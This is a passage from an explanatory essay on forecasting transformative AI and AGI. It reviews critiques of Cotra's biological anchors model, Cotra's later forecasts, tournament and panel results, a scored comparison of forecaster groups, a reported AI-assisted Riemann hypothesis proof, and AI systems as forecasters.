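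Karnofsky replied that the report was more useful for setting rough bounds on the date than for pinpointing it. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the model. No new approach had displaced deep learning by then, and AI had improved roughly in step with computation, as Cotra had assumed. The stranger anchors also mattered little, because the very high and very low ones cancel out, and a model that keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that 2050 was too late, though so far for a different reason than the one he gave.

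That reply also weakens the complaint that Cotra chose the weights by judgement, but it doesn't answer the deeper worry that a biological anchor can push the forecast the wrong way. In 2022 the Chinchilla study showed that developers could get better results from the same computation by training smaller networks on more data. Cotra's framework fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so the study implied that a network of that size needed more data than the report had assumed, and therefore that TAI was further off. A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) objected that a more efficient way to train AI can hardly delay TAI. Another answered that the inference holds if brains are themselves trained about as efficiently as possible. The first reader's argument is stronger, because the second assumes a lot about brains.

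Other critics accept the estimates but doubt that computation is enough. In *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin (linkpost)*, Lin argued that the network designs of 2022 might not scale up to AGI at all. Lin also questioned whether evolution sets an upper limit on the computation needed. Repeating evolution's search would work only if researchers could specify a set of designs that includes a working one and that they can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that. The forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* adds that evolution needed an environment as well as neurons, and that simulating one could take far more computation. One reply was that nobody will ever get near that anchor. The anchor has a weight of 10%, so it has little effect on the median, but it matters to anyone who wants a date by which TAI is nearly certain.

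The model also leaves out politics. A reader of Cotra's update pointed out that governments could easily control the few factories that make advanced chips. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that ignored it would look bad in hindsight.

### Cotra's later dates

By August 2022 Cotra's personal median had moved from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 35% chance of TAI by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Cotra's top reason was a lower bar for TAI. In the report, the bar was AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. Cotra now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because AI could then develop the rest itself. That research also looked learnable from short tasks, which favoured the anchors that require less compute. Investment in research would probably grow as AI became profitable, whereas the report had extended past trends. Deep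 learning had also kept improving, on some benchmarks faster than forecasters had predicted.

Only one of Cotra's reasons for moving her forecast ten years earlier was a simple correction to an input. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as the report assumed. Under the default trends, affordable computation grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold correction brings the date forward by about two and a half years. Most of the shift therefore came from her judgement about what AI would need to do and how the industry would behave.

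Readers noticed that the new figures assigned a probability of 3.75% a year to 2036 to 2040 and only 1% a year to the decade after. Cotra defended some drop in the yearly probability because developers can't keep multiplying their spending for long once a training run costs tens of billions of dollars. She placed that point in the 2040s or 2050s. One reader agreed that growth would slow eventually, but replied that the figures made sense only for someone fairly sure it would slow right around 2040.

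Cotra does not seem to have published a later median for TAI as the report defined it, but statements on narrower milestones point to much earlier dates. In an interview recorded in October 2025, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, Cotra expected AI to surpass top experts at remote work in the early 2030s. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow by less than a quarter.

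In the same forecast, Cotra guessed that by December AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A new model had already reached about 12 hours by February, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the guess to more than 100 hours. Cotra kept the probability of fully automated AI research that year at 10% but thought it far more likely within three to five years. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reported in August that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected in January. After METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. This conditional calculation is not Cotra's median forecast.

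### Superforecasters' inputs in two models

The most direct comparison of a model with human judgement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good reasoning and, on questions too far in the future to score, paid people for predicting what other forecasters would say.

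Several questions in the XPT forecasting tournament matched inputs to Cotra's model, such as the cost of the largest AI experiment and the price of computation. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how the organisers put the median answers of about 30 superforecasters into the model and left Cotra's distribution of required computation unchanged. This gave a median arrival date for TAI of about 2080 and roughly a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. After the tournament, the organisers also ran a survey that asked directly when TAI would arrive, which 78 superforecasters and nearly 60 experts answered.

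Hadshar and the institute repeated the exercise with Epoch's Direct Approach model of May 2023. The model works like biological anchors but replaces the biology with scaling laws, which are formulas that describe how a network's errors shrink as its training computation grows.

| Chance by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| TAI, from the Direct Approach model with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
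| TAI, from Cotra's model with their inputs | about 35% | |
| AGI, asked outright | 13% | 25% |
| TAI, asked outright | 3.8% | 16% |

The model gave a median of 2036 with Epoch's inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs. The largest cause of the difference was spending, which Epoch expected to grow by 34% to 91% a year and the superforecasters expected to grow by 6% to 11%.

One reading of the table is that the models omit obstacles that forecasters consider. On this reading, the superforecasters gave TAI only about a one-in-nine chance (3.8/35) even if the computation became affordable by 2070. Their written reasons are consistent with this: scaling might stop working, training data might run out, and war, recession or deliberate restraint might slow the field. They had never endorsed Cotra's estimate of the computation required, and forecasting a model's inputs does not show whether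 a person accepts the model.

The other reading is that the forecasters' views were inconsistent. The survey defined TAI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Superforecasters gave that a 3.75% chance by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100, and experts gave it 16% and 10%. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

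The growth definition explains part of the gap, since a person can expect very capable machines and still doubt that the economy will ever grow that fast. It doesn't explain the answers on AGI. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, almost exactly what Cotra's model gave for TAI with their inputs. In the survey afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The samples and definitions differ, but forecasts that give a lower probability for a later deadline are a poor standard for testing a model. The survey was also unpaid and involved no discussion, so superforecasters probably put less thought into their answers than into the inputs.

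### The inputs against what happened

By 2025 there were enough data to check Cotra's trends. John Crox did so in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, using a successor to Cotra's model that Davidson built in 2023. Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, and the model's original forecast was full automation of the economy by about 2040. Crox replaced its inputs with Epoch's measurements. Effective compute, which combines the quantity of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's settings.

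| Input | Cotra's default | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | about $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Operations per dollar | up 32% a year | up 35% to 60% a year, from a start nearly ten times higher |
| Efficiency of algorithms | up about 32% a year | roughly tripling every year |

The model's forecasts of spending and computing prices were fairly accurate. Cotra ignored the lengthening of training runs, which Astral Codex Ten considered a reasonable simplification at the time. The large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, and it compounds. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the other defaults stay the same, a developer in 2035 can afford as much compute, in 2020 terms, as the original inputs allow in 2052.

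Cotra had named the rate of algorithmic progress as the input that had received the least work. It came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can tune their methods to a fixed benchmark but not to a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. Without this adjustment, the forecast improvement in efficiency would have been 68% a year, still far short of tripling, so most of the error came from relying on image classifiers. Measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching that classifier was easy by 2020. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained early on that the whole algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image recognition.

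Faster growth alone moves the date in Davidson's model only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Crox argued that AI in 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, so full automation must need less computation than Davidson had thought. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective attributes the 2030 date to Epoch's growth figures alone. As Crox acknowledged, the 2.5% is a guess from a plausible range of 1% to 10%. About half of the correction is therefore a new judgement, made when many people already expected AGI soon.

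Even the measured growth rate, an input that can move the model's forecast by 17 years, is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects Epoch's exponential and attributes much of the gain to better data and to one-off optimisations that soon reach a ceiling. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a rate many times higher than Epoch's, at least for matching what another model has already done.

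Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research had criticised the model by 2022 for understating its uncertainty. Cotra spread the computation required over 28 orders of magnitude but used single fixed rates for chip prices and algorithmic progress, so the forecast looked more certain than it was. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that had become the usual median forecast by 2026. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that a higher rate of algorithmic progress would have led Cotra to adjust other inputs until the date looked respectable. There is no evidence that this happened, but with so many free inputs, it can't be ruled out. The published assumptions let readers check each input but don't explain why Cotra chose that combination.

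Later modellers have kept Cotra's growth trends but dropped the biological anchors. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate the computation needed to automate coding from the length of the coding tasks current AI can finish and how much it speeds up engineers. They say it is unclear what task length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would.

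## How well each kind of source has predicted AI progress

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast's dates have passed. But superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders have made shorter-term forecasts about AI, and enough of these have resolved to allow a comparison of the three groups.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put 172 questions to its superforecasters and experts, and 38 had resolved when the organisers published their first scores in September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

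| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four outcomes happened because language models improved faster than expected, and anyone who failed to foresee that would probably have missed all of them. It is therefore probably more accurate to count the outcomes as a single piece of evidence than as four independent ones. The geometric mean of the four ratios favours the experts by less than 3 to 1, whereas multiplying the ratios, which assumes independence,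 gives about 65 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between groups were not statistically significant. Superforecasters seem to have expected less of new technology in general, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate elsewhere. For example, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

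Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The result is still mildly encouraging for compute models, which mostly extend trends, despite Cotra's error about algorithms.

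### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast AI progress over the year, and 421 people did. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the 2047 of the researchers' survey. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
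|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
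| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

This group predicted benchmark results well. It was less accurate about AI's commercial and social effects, underestimating revenue by half and overestimating public concern. Cotra ranked third of the 421.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance, so a year of benchmark scores gave no reason to prefer either group's AGI dates. This is partly because people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI points out that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, and Eli Lifland, whose median was then about 2031, disagree largely about how much benchmark progress means.

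The LEAP panel predicted slower progress than AI Digest's followers did. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. According to Todd, AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

At the end of 2025 the panel also forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. With so few problems, the size of the jump doesn't mean much, but the forecast was still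 too slow, because the experts were predicting scores on this benchmark and the score they expected within five years came within weeks.

METR's time horizon is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In spring 2026, when the best result was an hour and a half, the panel forecast the figure for the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

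Superforecasters were no slower than experts on that question, and they also raised their ratings of AI's effect on society by more. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, leaving the two groups close together at about 8.

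### Company leaders, researchers and Metaculus

In October 2026 Todd compared all these groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would take six months took six to 18. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered extreme when it came out, also did well, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

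This ranking is informal because the leaders never answered the same questions as everyone else. They do worse in a stricter count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by September only one of the five it had settled had come true. Three of the four misses were company leaders' predictions for the end of 2025: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, though such a delay matters to anyone who wants a date. In January 2025 the leaders were saying AGI would take two to five years. If their delays grow in proportion to the time ahead, Todd's rule would put AGI between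 2027 and 2040.

AI researchers predicted progress more accurately in 2016 than in 2022. In the 2016 survey, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that they had got the overall pace roughly right, although games and robotics had advanced more slowly than they expected and language faster. In the next edition, in 2022, researchers expected AI to start writing simple Python code in about 2027, but 80,000 Hours puts the actual date at 2023 or 2024.

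There is little scored evidence on how well Metaculus predicts AI progress. Its spring 2026 contest had 297 scored questions in 17 categories, one of them AI, but the results give no separate score for that category. Changes in its AGI forecast are indirect evidence. The median was 50 years away in 2020 and about five years away by early 2025. The predicted date moved four decades earlier in that time, so at least one of the two forecasts must have been badly wrong. The median then moved later, to 2033, by February 2026 before returning to 2030, so users may also have overreacted to a quiet period.

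### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest error was in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

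Whether this meets the researchers' milestone depends on how much human help the milestone allows. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If a mathematician is allowed to guide the AI, the milestone was reached 28 years early. The proof may not count if the AI must work alone, but it is hard to believe that automating Alpöge's share of the work will take until 2054.

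LEAP's version of the question removes the doubt, because it counts AI that solves *or substantially assists* in solving a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's white paper, reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Experts disagreed widely, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of them gave 81% or more for 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

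Later forecasts were no better. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this miss alone doesn't show that the forecasts were bad. But the other misses were all in the same direction, which makes bad luck a poor explanation. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw rapid progress in mathematics. When he predicted it in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

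Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and few jobs offer such clear feedback. The researchers' 28-year error about a theorem doesn't mean that their HLMI forecasts are off by as much.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

Defenders of superforecasters can fairly say that results on a few AI questions shouldn't outweigh a long record across many subjects. People who have learned to tell a 10% chance from a 30% chance should keep that skill when the subject changes, and superforecasters' caution did not worsen their overall results in the 2022 tournament.

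Forecasters learned their skill on short-term questions about politics and economics, most of which reward betting that little will change. Metaculus's instructions for its own forecasting bots include the advice that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This habit has made forecasts about AI less accurate. Todd describes a related mistake. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell between the faster trend and the older one, but the faster trend continued.

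The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants in the 2022 tournament who were more accurate on the resolved questions also gave similar estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Picking out the most accurate people therefore wouldn't have settled what to believe about those risks. Short-range skill could still be useful at long range, but nobody knows yet whose long-range estimates are right. These estimates were of risks rather than AGI dates, but AI Digest's survey had the same result for dates.

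Another defence of the slow forecasters is that progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily translate into economic impact. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters predicted. But Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 quite possible, predicted this too, so the outcome is only weak evidence for slower timelines. The economic forecasts that missed were usually too low. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The defence is still somewhat convincing for definitions such as HLMI, because companies can buy a great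 deal of AI long before it can do every job.

The objection that misses are correlated is stronger within a single round of forecasts than across several. The superforecasters of 2022 could blame one surprise, the sudden success of language models. LEAP's panelists made their forecasts after that surprise and still underestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and again in spring 2026. That amounts to perhaps three pieces of evidence, not the dozen or more that a list of benchmarks suggests. The followers of AI Digest showed that the error is avoidable.

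80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts from five groups and concluded that none is especially reliable, and that they neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030. The forecasts can't identify a specific year, but they are more informative than that conclusion suggests, because predictions about capabilities have strongly tended to be too late, with company leaders the main exception. The size of the error varies too much to give a standard number of years to subtract from an AGI forecast. The time horizon forecast was off by about seven months, the hard coding forecast by five years and the mathematics forecast by 28 years.

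### AI forecasters

In July 2026, several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in a Metaculus contest a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within what chance could produce. A year earlier, the margin was about 20 points.

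Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the first result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are sound. The human scores date from 2024, and the superforecasters mostly worked alone, although they do better in teams. AI systems may also be copying market prices. On questions taken from prediction markets, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the benchmark's 527 forecasters and found that none, human or machine, reliably beat the prices they were given.

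The risk that an AI system will copy existing forecasts matters more for AGI than for most subjects. A system that searches the web for AGI forecasts will find Metaculus, AI Impacts and *AI 2027*, so its answer may mostly combine their forecasts and add little new evidence.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a human forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that an AI forecaster can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. That speed makes it practical to break an AGI forecast into hundreds of parts, update each one daily and catch contradictions such as the superforecasters' lower probability for a later deadline than for an earlier one. Many of those parts would be conditional, such as the chance of AGI by 2035 if spending on computation stops growing. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions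 in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the experts expect gradual improvement.

However, the speed comes from grounding forecasts in historical base rates, and nothing like AGI has happened before. AI systems also gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem, so they seem to have inherited human forecasters' bias about AI as well as their skill. They are also hard to test on old long-range questions, because the recent text they were trained on may contain the answers.

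In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Their forecasts of 7% and 8.8% fell within the 5% to 10% range given by a human superforecaster. The agreement is impressive, but the first system's forecast depended on a view about when advanced AI would arrive. Its explanation described halving colds in 14 years as extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration".
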